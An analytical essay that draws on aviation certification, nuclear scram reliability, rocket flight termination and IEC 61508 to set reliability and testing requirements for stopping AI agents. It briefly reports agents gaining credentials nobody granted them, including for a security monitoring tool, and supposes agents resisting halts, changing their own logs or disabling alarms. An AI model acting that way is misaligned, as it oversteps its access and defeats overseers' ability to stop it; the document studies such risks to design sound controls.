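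Software is treated differently because it doesn't wear out. It fails when certain circumstances trigger a mistake in its design, and the JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many mistakes remain after testing. Regulators therefore assign software a level of development rigour based on how bad its failure would be. DO-178C, the industry standard they recognise, defines levels from A, for catastrophic effects, to E, for none. Level A has 71 objectives, while level D, for minor effects, has 26. At level A, developers trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

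These levels describe how carefully people built the software, and regulators do not translate them into failure rates. A safety analysis can therefore list a numerical failure rate for a sensor and a letter for the program that reads the sensor.

A language model could hardly qualify for level A, because nobody wrote its behaviour as requirements and code. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, looked at five sectors, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that all of them combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest. Such guarantees require a first-principles blueprint of the system, which AI developers lack. But the program around the model is ordinary software, and so is the code that revokes an agent's passwords or cuts its connection. Developers could build both to level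 A today, provided that neither relies on the model's cooperation.

### Safeguards that have already failed

A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens. For example, the broken part may be a backup, so the aircraft flies normally until the main system fails too. The FAA says that before 2024 its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure plus one more failure could cause a catastrophe.

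Under the 2024 rule, manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise keep the time they stay hidden as short as possible. The rule is stricter where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer then has to show that:

- adding further fault tolerance is impractical
- once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour
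- the probabilities of the hidden failures add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The 1-in-a-billion limit still applies to the combination of the two failures. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed, the other failure must occur no more than about once per million hours.

A stop mechanism for an AI agent is this kind of backup, because the agent works just as well when the mechanism is broken. Suppose the mechanism breaks without warning once every 1,000 days on average. To keep the chance that it is broken below 1 in 1,000, the operator has to check it every day. With monthly checks, it is broken about 1.5 percent of the time, which exceeds the 1 percent failure rate the bookkeeping firm claimed for its halt. With yearly checks, it is broken about 16 percent of the time.

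MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an unsigned critique of the circular, uses an example to show why the failure rate alone is misleading. Suppose a hidden fault arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics check for it every 10 flights, the fleet makes 70 flights on which one more failure would be catastrophic. If they check every 10,000 flights, it makes 70,000 such flights, so the risk is a thousand times greater even though the fault arises equally often. MathPages also argues that the FAA's final text garbles the formula for averaging this risk over flights. An operator who reports how often a stop mechanism breaks but not how long it stays broken would hide the same difference in risk.

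The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to periodic checks where practical. For an AI agent, that could mean sending a harmless test command every few minutes and raising an alarm if no reply arrives. This tests the command link, but not whether someone would order the stop or whether the agent's subprocesses would end, so the operator still needs full drills.

The agent's frequent emergencies are a harder problem. Aviation can tolerate a backup that is dead 1 time in 1,000 because the system it backs up rarely fails. The bookkeeping agent has two emergencies in 2,000 working hours, or one per 1,000 hours. Even if its stop mechanism were dead only 1 time in 1,000 and otherwise always worked, it would fail to halt an emergency about once per million hours. On aviation's scale, that rate is acceptable for a major failure condition but a thousand times too high for a catastrophic one.

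### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within two years of the type's entry into service, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In each case, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading. A program called MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. It responded to the false reading by moving the tail to push the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

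The rules against single failures did not exclude this design because they apply only to catastrophic conditions. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. That classification allows a probability 10,000 times higher than a catastrophic one does, permits a single point of failure and requires less analysis.

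The assumption about pilots was poorly tested. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail's movement but not the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. The crews who died faced several alarms at once. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic.

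Outside checks didn't correct the mistake. The FAA lets authorised employees of a manufacturer make certification findings on its behalf, and it had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's documents had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function.

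Boeing arguably misapplied the method, since a "catastrophic" grade would have ruled out the single sensor. But the method made that error easy. Nobody could put a number on the pilots' reliability, yet the analysis treated their correct response as nearly certain. Its least certain part therefore lowered the standard for everything else. The FAA has since improved its guidance by asking manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all.

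An operator could easily fall into the same circular reasoning with an AI agent, grading its errors as minor because staff can always stop it, and then accepting a less reliable stop mechanism because the errors are minor. It is safer to grade the harm as if no halt occurs, and then derive the requirements for the halt from that grade.

### Does the record vindicate the number?

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can establish reliability this high before an aircraft enters service, because testing would take far too many hours. Engineers instead calculate the figure from component tests and assumptions, for instance that failures are independent and that test conditions resemble real ones. Some of those assumptions will be wrong in ways no expert could have known. Downer's main example is an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in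 1988, after small fatigue cracks joined up in a way engineers had not expected.

Airliners are extremely safe, as Downer accepts, but he attributes this to experience rather than to the calculations. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and investigators have spent decades learning from crashes of similar aircraft. In his view, the reliability of a new airliner is believable because it closely resembles older ones with long records.

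The aviation industry replies that the whole system works. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. The FAA maintains that service experience shows its combination of fail-safe design, judgement and numerical guidance to be acceptable. This safety record is strong evidence for the combination, but it can't confirm a figure of 1 in a billion for any one failure condition. Vincent, who supports the method, points out that no systematic process tests the assumptions behind the figures over an aircraft's working life, though investigators may revisit them after an accident.

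New designs are the best way to tell the two explanations apart, and their record is mixed. The MAX failed in one of its few new functions. Concorde, the aircraft for which regulators derived the number, had one fatal crash in roughly a quarter of a million flight hours, a worse rate than the 1 in a million they had started from. But that is a single event, and it began with debris from another aircraft on the runway. The Airbus A320 is evidence against Downer. It brought digital flight controls to airliners in 1988 and, after several early crashes, it and its successors built up an excellent record. So aviation can absorb a large change, but perhaps only after a period of learning from crashes. Downer seems right to me about the number, but the record is good evidence for the design rules and the habit of investigating every crash.

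Neither argument carries over easily to AI models that developers replace every few months. A million agents running around the clock would log a billion hours in six weeks, but those hours would come from copies that share the same flaws, over a period too short for anyone to investigate failures and correct the design. The next model may behave differently for reasons its developers can't trace, so its predecessor's record is only weak evidence of how reliable it will be.

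The stop mechanism doesn't have to change as often as the models do. An operator could keep the same code for revoking passwords and cutting connections through many generations of models, test it constantly and investigate every failure, much as aviation does with a proven component. That would build a record of how reliably the mechanism carries out a command, but the record of how agents respond to being stopped would start again with each new model.

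## How reliable must the shutdown of a nuclear reactor be?

The argument over how often a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown may fail is the closest precedent for a halt guarantee. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, control rods drop or shoot into the core, absorb neutrons, and end the chain reaction within seconds. Standby pumps must then keep cooling the fuel, so a scram, like the order to stop an AI agent, is only part of reaching a safe state. From 1969 to 1984, US regulators and the nuclear industry disagreed about whether scrams were reliable enough. They never agreed on a failure probability, and the rule that ended the dispute didn't require them to.

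### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen by tracing the ways they could unfold. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a pump failure, and considers whether each safeguard in turn works or fails. The sequence splits into two branches at each safeguard, forming an event tree. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of the outcome at its end. Each probability must account for what has already failed on that branch.

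The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, drew a small tree of this kind in 1983 for plants built by Westinghouse. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) gives the values. The initiating event is an "anticipated transient", a disturbance that engineers expect from time to time and that requires a scram. The analysts assumed that each reactor has four a year and that a scram fails 3 times in 100,000. If the scram fails, the plant can still avoid serious damage if the pressure stays too low to deform vital valves, backup pumps supply the steam generators with water, and other pumps inject boron, which absorbs neutrons. The chance that at least one of these defences fails was about 4.8 percent.

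| Scram | Other defences | Outcome | Frequency at one reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not called on | Ordinary shutdown | About 4 a year |
| Fails | All work | Shutdown by other means | About once in 9,000 years |
| Fails | At least one fails | Possible core melt | About once in 170,000 years |

The last figure is 4 × 3/100,000 × 0.048, or 5.8 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). An operator could draw the same kind of tree for an AI agent, with the five links of a halt as its first branches and spending caps or restorable backups as the later ones. The method's main weakness would carry over, because the tree in effect gives a probability of zero to any way the halt could fail that the analyst doesn't think of.

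### Goals for the whole plant

An event tree gives a frequency, but someone must still decide what frequency is low enough. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes how the agency decided. Under its 1986 policy, a reactor should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

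Estimates of deaths are especially uncertain because they depend on everything that happens after radioactive material escapes, so the NRC works mostly with earlier stages of an accident. It aims for core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, a rate that would still mean one damaged core a century on average in a fleet of 100 reactors. It also proposed that large releases of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1993 its staff gave up trying to define "large", having concluded that any definition would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. They instead proposed combining the core damage figure with a limit on the chance that the containment building fails once the core is damaged. The agency's advisers supported a limit of 1 in 10.

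The commissioners didn't want anyone to use these figures as licensing requirements, because the estimates were too uncertain. They later told their staff to state in the policy that NRC safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Like aviation's analysis, an earlier version of the policy left out sabotage, in this case because there was no basis for measuring its risk.

### The dispute over scrams

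The advisers also recommended that no single issue or type of accident use up more than about a tenth of any objective. Regulators had already treated scram failures this way. In 1973, the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set an objective of at most 1 unacceptable accident in a million reactor-years and allocated a tenth of that, or 1 in 10 million reactor-years, to failures to scram.

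The NRC staff report *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) relaxed this to 1 in a million. The staff argued that scram failures at that rate would contribute only a small part of a reactor's total risk, and that exceeding the pressure limit wouldn't always melt the core. They admitted that the origin of the widely used 1-in-a-million figure was "unclear". Aviation's assumption of 100 catastrophic failure conditions has a similarly unclear origin.

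The more important change was in the demand rate. The 1973 analysis had assumed one disturbance per reactor per year. By 1978, records from operating plants showed about ten, of which five to eight, depending on the type of reactor, would have had significant consequences without a scram. The staff estimated that a scram would fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two ranges gives one failure every 1,250 to 20,000 reactor-years. For their main calculation, the staff used six demands a year and 3 failures in 100,000 demands, which gives about 2 failures in 10,000 reactor-years, or 200 times the relaxed objective.

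Making scrams more reliable could hardly have closed such a gap on its own, because they would have had to fail less than once in 6 million demands. The staff calculated that demonstrating a failure rate of even 1 in a million, with only 50 percent confidence, would take 58,000 reactor-years without a failure. The 150 or so plants then running worldwide would have needed almost 400 years to accumulate that much operating time.

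### One failure in 700 reactor-years

The estimate of scram reliability came from nearly 700 reactor-years of operating experience, which included one potential failure, at Kahl in Germany in 1963. The plant's operators had replaced all the relays that trigger a scram, and the new ones passed their tests. About two weeks later, a routine test showed that every relay had stuck. The manufacturer had not cured a protective coating properly, so it hardened in the heat of normal operation and held the contacts closed.

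The design was supposed to be fail-safe, because a loss of power would release the relays and trigger a scram, but this did not work once the contacts stuck. Relays of this type had a long and successful record. The trouble apparently began when the manufacturer moved production to another factory.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation, left Kahl out of its estimate because engineers had since corrected the fault. It also added about 75,000 scrams on naval reactors, a number it inferred from conversations because the records were classified. EPRI's central estimate was 3 failures in a million demands, while the staff's was 110 in a million. According to *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, an essay for the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lochbaum, 2018), some participants gave far more extreme estimates of the rate of scram failures, from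 as high as 1 in 1,000 reactor-years to well below 1 in 10 million.

The NRC staff replied that correcting one fault may hardly improve a very reliable system. Suppose a system can fail in ten ways, each expected once in 10,000 reactor-years. The first failure will probably occur within 1,000 reactor-years, and removing its cause lowers the total failure rate by only a tenth. Nobody knew how many ways the actual shutdown system could fail, so nobody could say how much the repair improved its reliability.

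The staff had the stronger argument, and their reasoning applies to any AI developer that fixes the flaw behind a failed halt and then drops the failure from its statistics. In July 2026, repairing the known flaws also contained OpenAI's agents only briefly.

### Browns Ferry and Salem

Reactor manufacturers had defended the mechanical parts of the scram system with particular confidence. Their studies concluded that the control rod drives were very unlikely to fail together, because parts wear at different rates. On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama pressed the scram buttons during a routine shutdown, with the reactor at about 30 percent power. The NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980) reports that 76 of the 185 rods didn't go all the way in, all of them on the east side of the core. A second attempt left 59 rods partly withdrawn, and a third left 47. The fourth attempt,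 about 15 minutes after the first, fully inserted all the rods.

Each rod had its own hydraulic piston, but a piston can move only if the water it displaces has somewhere to go. The pistons for half of the rods emptied into the same pipe and tank. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 80-17* attributes the failure mainly to water that had collected there undetected. The best explanation in NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17 Supplement No. 1* (1980) was a blocked vent or drain, but according to Lochbaum nobody ever proved it. The manufacturers may well have been right about the drives, but the failure was in the plumbing that the drives shared.

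Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey had two circuit breakers, and either could drop all the control rods by cutting the current to the magnets that held them up. In February 1983, both failed to open on an automatic signal, twice in three days. NRC's *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* (1983) calls this the first time a US commercial plant had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to improper maintenance of the device that trips each breaker, and Lochbaum adds that the lubricant had in effect turned to glue. The second breaker offered no protection because the same maintenance had disabled it. The NRC had warned plants about closely related breaker problems three times before.

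The first failure, on 22 February, went unnoticed. NRC (1983) explained that a supervisor ordered a manual scram at about the same moment as the automatic signal, and that the manual scram took effect 3.6 seconds after that signal. Plant staff checked the order of events on a computer printout but not the intervals between them, and concluded that the automatic system had worked. They restarted the reactor the next day. On 25 February the breakers failed again, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later.

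Nobody was in danger on either day because the reactor was at low power. According to the NRC, if a typical plant of this design were at full power and no water was reaching the steam generators, operators would have about a minute and a half to shut down the reactor by hand before the pressure rose to a level that could damage the valves needed for emergency cooling. Westinghouse calculated that the pressure at Salem itself would only just have reached that level.

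If the chance of a failed scram is 3 in 100,000, two independent failures in a row would have a probability of about 1 in a billion. But both failures at Salem came from one latent fault, which a prompt human response hid for three days. The same could easily happen with an AI agent. If an engineer revokes an agent's passwords just as an automatic monitor should have done so, the log will show a successful halt. Whoever reviews the log needs to find out which mechanism stopped the agent and whether the others would have done so.

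### The rule of 1984

The NRC's rule of June 1984 didn't require anyone to prove how reliable a scram was. The agency's 2003 review names uncertainty about that reliability as a major reason for adopting the rule. The rule made plants add equipment that works differently from the existing shutdown system and independently of it:

- Boiling-water reactors, all built by General Electric, needed a second way to trigger the rods, an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core, which reduces power, and a minimum capacity to inject boron.
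- Pressurised-water reactors needed separate equipment to start the backup water supply and stop the turbine after a failed scram.
- Pressurised-water reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox or Combustion Engineering also needed a second scram system, because their pressure would rise further.

The NRC dealt with the breakers separately. In 1983 it ordered better maintenance and testing, and at some plants a second automatic device to trip each breaker. With the rule, it also recommended that plant owners set up a programme to keep the shutdown system reliable and that they reduce the number of scrams.

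This was a sensible response to a failure rate that nobody could estimate precisely. Defences that fail 1 time in 20 lower the risk twentyfold, whether scrams fail once in 10,000 demands or once in a million, provided that the defences don't share a flaw with the scram system. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a cap on what it can spend or delete, enforced by a system that doesn't use the stop mechanism's passwords, network or code.

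By then the objective had changed again, and the NRC staff were aiming for no more than 1 such accident in 100,000 reactor-years, a hundred times looser than in 1973. They treated even this as a goal rather than a requirement, because some plants might have found it too expensive to meet. Affordability influenced the figure at least as much as safety did.

### Where the improvement came from

The 2003 review compared what the NRC had expected from the rule with experience up to 1999. These are its figures for Westinghouse reactors:

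| | Expected | Outcome | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams per reactor-year | 4 | 0.5 | 8 times |
| Scram failures per million demands | 30 | 21 | 1.4 times |
| Chance that the other defences fail | 4.8% | 4.7% | Almost none |
| Accidents per million reactor-years | 5.8 | 0.5 | About 12 times |

Most of the gain came from needing fewer scrams. At plants built by Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, better estimates of scram reliability contributed more, but the fall in scrams still accounted for a factor of eight. The NRC concluded that the new equipment had probably reduced risk less than the recommendation to scram less often.

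All four makes of reactor met the goal of 1 in 100,000 on a generic basis, though the risk analyses of six plant owners did not meet the expectations for their type. The NRC had recorded no complete failure of a shutdown system since 1984, but its estimates of scram unreliability, with statistical uncertainty included, ranged from 1.8 to 57 failures per million demands.

The choice of method mattered as much. For General Electric reactors, a model based on component failures since 1984 gave a failure probability of 5.8 in a million. Counting failures of the whole system, including Browns Ferry, gave 120 in a million. The estimate still depended on whether analysts counted old failures, as it had in the dispute over Kahl a quarter of a century earlier.

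Estimates of human reliability varied even more. Operators of boiling-water reactors may have as little as two minutes to start the boron injection after a failed scram. In a sample of 33 plants, the owners' estimates of the chance that operators would fail to do so ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, although the plants had similar designs, procedures and training. Unlike aviation regulators, nuclear analysts assign crews a failure probability, but a range this wide suggests that the estimates reflect differences between analysts more than differences between operators. A firm that estimates how reliably its engineers will decide to stop an agent should expect the same problem.

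Lochbaum objects that the rule was "too little, too late" and deserves almost none of the credit. In his account, the average reactor went from eight scrams in 1980 to fewer than two a year by 1992 because owners gradually corrected faulty equipment, bad procedures and gaps in training. He attributes the better reliability of scrams to the repairs that the NRC ordered after Browns Ferry and Salem.

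The timing supports him on scrams. Industry figures in the NRC's review show automatic scrams falling from six per reactor in 1980 to four in 1983, before the rule existed. The recommendation issued with the rule may have helped continue the decline, but nobody can now separate its effect from the existing trend. His case against the added equipment is weaker. The equipment is meant to limit the damage when a scram fails for a reason nobody has foreseen. No such failure has happened, so we can't judge the equipment's worth from the record. But new causes keep appearing. By the late 1990s, plants were burning their fuel for longer, which distorted some fuel assemblies and made control rods go in slowly or incompletely, a problem nobody had considered when writing the rule.

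### Needing the halt less often

In 1978 the NRC staff rejected reducing the number of disturbances as a solution, because meeting the objective that way alone would have meant eliminating about 99 percent of them. They were right that this was impractical, but a smaller reduction later proved very useful. The frequency of accidents is the frequency of demands for a halt multiplied by the probability that the halt fails, so halving either one halves the frequency of accidents.

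If the bookkeeping agent had one emergency a year instead of two, the yearly chance of a halt failure would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. A halt that failed in 1 demand out of 200 instead of 1 in 100 would achieve the same, but the firm would need about 600 faultless drills to support a claim of 1 in 200, whereas it can check the number of emergencies by counting them. An operator can reduce that number by withholding tools and permissions the agent doesn't need, or by having it work on copies of records, so that fewer of its mistakes become emergencies.

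The arithmetic assumes that the remaining demands are no harder than the ones that disappeared. If better permissions prevent the simple accidents and leave only cases where an agent resists being stopped, the halt will fail more often per demand than before.

The number of recorded scrams can also fall when the need for them has not. The NRC's review noted that operators were probably under more implicit pressure to avoid scrams than they had been in 1984. The review also counted only automatic scrams, and including manual ones would have roughly doubled the total. Similarly, a company that rewards its staff for uninterrupted runs may record fewer halts even if its agents need to be stopped just as often. The calculation should use how often an agent needed to be stopped, including the times when nobody tried to stop it.

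Real demands for a shutdown also reveal latent failures, as the second one at Salem did. As an agent's emergencies become rarer, the firm therefore has to run more drills to find such failures.

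## What do other industries require of a stop function?

The nuclear industry never agreed on an acceptable failure probability for scrams, but the FAA, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, has set one for the system that ends a flight when a rocket goes astray. That system exists only to halt a machine that has become dangerous, so its rules are a more direct model for halting an AI agent than the rules for airliners or reactors.

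A flight safety system tracks the rocket and compares its path with limits the operator set before launch. If the rocket crosses a limit, the system shuts off the engines or sets off explosive charges, so that the propellant disperses before it can reach anyone. An officer on the ground used to make that decision, but now a computer may. Wilde (2019), in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, reported that all US orbital launches up to then had used some form of flight safety system, and that no US space launch had caused a public casualty.

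### Assuming that the rocket fails

The required reliability depends on how much harm a failure would do. The FAA measures this in conditional expected casualties, the average number of people in areas outside the operator's control who would be killed or seriously injured if a particular failure happened:

conditional expected casualties = expected casualties from the failure ÷ probability of the failure.

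Suppose an engine fault has a 1 in 100 chance of happening on a launch and adds 0.00005 to the launch's expected casualties. Its conditional expected casualties, the number expected if the fault happens, are 0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005. If engineers later decide that the fault is ten times less likely, it adds a tenth as much to the launch's expected casualties, but the conditional figure is still 0.005.

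Wilde illustrates the measure with the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up over Texas in 2003. Investigators calculated between 0.14 and 0.36 conditional expected casualties on the ground, depending on how much debris survived the fall. Nobody on the ground was hurt. If the shuttle had come down one orbit later and scattered its debris over Houston, the chance of at least one casualty would have been 89 percent or more.

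This measure usefully leaves out the least certain number, the rocket's failure rate, so an operator can't weaken the requirement by estimating that rate optimistically. According to Wilde, even the most reliable expendable rockets failed about 1 percent of the time. New rockets failed on roughly 30 percent of first launches if the manufacturer was experienced, and about twice as often if it wasn't.

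The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) tells operators to calculate the harm from a failure as if nobody aborts the flight, which rules out the circular reasoning Boeing used with MCAS. Operators do this for every reasonably foreseeable failure, and usually for each second of flight so that averaging doesn't hide the harm possible during a brief pass over a crowd. A failure is "reasonably foreseeable" if a methodical assessment of the whole system would identify it, with no probability threshold.

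The highest result determines which kind of system the rocket needs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, as in force in August 2026, sets the upper and lower tiers below. The FAA's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) gives the reliability figure for the middle tier.

| Conditional expected casualties | Flight safety system | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | None required | None |
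| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | Reduced reliability | 0.900 at 95 percent confidence (draft) |
| More than 0.01 | Highly reliable | 0.999 at 95 percent confidence |

A reliability of 0.999 allows 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The confidence level means that a less reliable system would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing evidence this good. The requirement applies separately to the equipment on the rocket and the equipment on the ground, so a system that needs both could fail about 1 time in 500 and still comply. A rocket in the lowest tier must still meet the limits for any launch, which are 1 expected casualty among the public in 10,000 launches and a 1 in a million chance of casualty for any one person.

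### How firm are these numbers?

The 0.999 figure is well established. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight safety system analysis* (2011) already included it. Demonstrating it by trials alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so operators instead derive it from an analysis of the design and tests of the components.

The middle tier is much less settled. In 2019 the FAA proposed a reliability of 0.975, or 1 failure in 40. The rule it adopted gives no figure for that tier. In its 2021 workshop slides, *Flight Abort Rule Development*, the agency said only that it expected more rigour as the potential harm approached 0.01. The 2025 draft would accept 1 failure in 10, four times the rate proposed in 2019 for the same range of harm.

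Under the draft, developers wouldn't have to measure even the lower figure, 0.900, directly. The FAA would consider it met if they followed its requirements for designing the system, testing the components and checking the whole system before launch. They would typically test one to three units of each component in conditions somewhat harsher than those predicted for flight. The draft doesn't address the software.

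The boundary of 0.01 is based on a comparison with aircraft. Wilde found that about one person on the ground dies for every 100 fatal crashes of small private and business aircraft. A rocket failure at the boundary is therefore about as harmful to bystanders as one of those crashes, but rockets fail far more often, so they aren't as safe. The general limits on expected casualties have to account for the difference in failure rates.

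An operator could sort AI agents in the same way, by assuming that an agent goes wrong and asking what it could do before it ran out of opportunities. An agent that summarises public documents might need no dedicated stop mechanism, while one that controls a power grid would need a very reliable one. This avoids estimating how often an agent misbehaves, which nobody can do well. But a rocket can't take on more propellant in flight, while an agent can gain access as it runs, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they picked up passwords that nobody had given them. The assessment therefore has to include access an agent could plausibly obtain, which is harder to list than the access it was given.

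### A stop mechanism that survives the emergency

The 2025 draft requires a flight termination system to be able to survive the conditions in which it may have to act, and this rule matters more for AI agents than any of the draft's figures. If the system can't survive them, the FAA counts its reliability as zero, however well it performs in calmer conditions. The draft makes some allowance for liquid-fuelled rockets, which tend to break up by themselves in a violent failure. Solid-fuelled motors usually stay in one piece, so their termination systems have to survive.

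Many stop mechanisms for AI agents would probably fail this test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If an agent can use such credentials to disable the alarm or lock out the responders, a thousand successful drills with a harmless agent don't show that the mechanism would work in the emergency that matters most. The operator should give the mechanism no credit in that emergency and rely on something the agent can't reach.

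The rules also require the system to act before control is lost. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must end the flight when the rocket approaches conditions that would compromise the system itself, if continued flight could then carry the rocket past a safety limit. It must also act if tracking data becomes invalid and further flight could break a limit. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to stop it when it starts changing its own logs or when the monitor can no longer observe it, without waiting for proof of harm.

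Stopping can be the more dangerous choice for rockets too. Late in a launch, breaking up the vehicle may scatter debris over people it would otherwise have flown past. Operators therefore have to set limits that don't trigger an abort when it would increase the risk to the public. The FAA also counts needless terminations as failures when it defines a termination system's reliability, so a system that destroys healthy rockets can't qualify as reliable just by destroying every faulty one.

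### The delay on Starship's first flight

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket on the first test flight of the full vehicle. The rocket left its expected path, and the automatic flight safety system issued the destruct command. The FAA (2023) wrote in its letter closing the investigation that the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, estimated the delay at about 40 seconds. The investigation produced 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system.

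The system detected the problem and sent the command to destroy the rocket, but the rocket took too long to break up. Nobody was hurt, because it was over the sea. This would count as a successful halt in a log that recorded only whether the command was sent, or whether the rocket was eventually destroyed.

When operators decide where to set the limits, they have to allow for the time between a rocket crossing a limit and the system activating. If they underestimate how long a rocket takes to break up, the limits will be too close to the people they protect on every flight, not only the one where the unexpected delay happens.

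Stopping time also matters for AI agents. If an agent can send 20 payments a minute and a halt takes five minutes, 100 payments may go out after the order to stop. A firm that can tolerate 150 bad payments therefore has to give the order by the 50th. It needs to time every drill from the order until the agent reaches a safe state, and to plan for the slow results rather than the average.

### Safety integrity levels

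Factories and chemical plants contain thousands of automatic stop functions, such as pressure trips and the light curtains that stop a press when someone reaches in. The standard IEC 61508 grades these functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of risk limits from many fields, lists the limits for each level.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: failures per demand | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
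|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The columns match at the boundary between them, which is one demand a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails 1 time in 10 fails about once in 100,000 hours.

The table also allows a rough comparison of industries. The FAA's two figures for rockets match the limits for levels 1 and 3. The NRC's estimate that a scram fails 3 times in 100,000 would meet the limit for level 4. The bookkeeping firm's claim of 1 failure in 100 only just reaches level 2.

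These limits apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Engineers can estimate how often relays fail by watching many of them for a long time. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, the design, the software or the maintenance instructions, like the poor maintenance that disabled both breakers at Salem. It causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, and every copy built or maintained in the same way has it. How often it causes a failure depends on how often those conditions occur, which can change suddenly when people start using the system differently.

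The standard therefore controls systematic faults by regulating how people work. It recommends techniques for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing a system, and these become more demanding as the level rises. At level 4, it strongly recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a design. Aviation treats software in much the same way. A level 3 certificate under the standard combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a judgement about everything else.

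Some reliability researchers object that software failures do have a rate, because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. That is true as long as the pattern of use stays the same, but an AI agent's inputs change with every new job, and an agent trying to avoid a halt may search for an input that prevents it. It would therefore be unwise to assign a safety integrity level to a monitor built on a language model just because it missed few problems in testing.

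### How often to test

Suppose that a stop mechanism breaks silently at a constant rate λ, and that a test at regular intervals of length T always finds the fault, which somebody then repairs at once. At a time t after a test, the chance that the mechanism has already broken is about λ × t, provided that this is small. The chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. For an emergency that comes at a random moment, the average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

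λT ÷ 2.

Another way to see this is that a break happens halfway between two tests on average, so it stays hidden for half the interval.

If the stop path for an AI agent breaks once in ten years, its failure rate, λ, is 0.1 per year. With monthly tests, the average probability that the stop path is broken when needed is 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.4 percent.

| Test interval | Average probability of failure on demand |
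|---|---|
| One year | About 5 percent |
| One month | About 0.4 percent |
| One day | About 0.014 percent |

Considering only the probability of failure, the same equipment would meet the limit for level 1 with yearly tests, level 2 with monthly tests and level 3 with daily tests. Testing a stop command every day costs little, so daily testing may be the cheapest improvement an operator can make.

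The improvement disappears when emergencies come more often than tests. One break in ten years is about 1.1 per 100,000 hours, which just misses even level 1 in the right-hand column. For a gate that blocks several bad payments a day, even a nightly test comes too late. A better design stops payments when the gate breaks. The FAA encourages this approach for rockets, with valves that close when they lose power, but it also requires an analysis of the needless terminations they may cause.

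The bookkeeping agent has two emergencies a year, just past the standard's dividing line. But if the firm tests daily, a test will almost always find the fault before the next emergency, so the formula is still a good guide.

Frequent partial tests can leave a stop function less reliable than less frequent full tests. Suppose a daily test message finds 90 percent of faults, and only a full drill once a year finds the rest. The faults that the daily test can find contribute about 0.012 percentage points to the average probability of failure, and the others contribute 0.5 percentage points. The total is slightly worse than with one full test a month.

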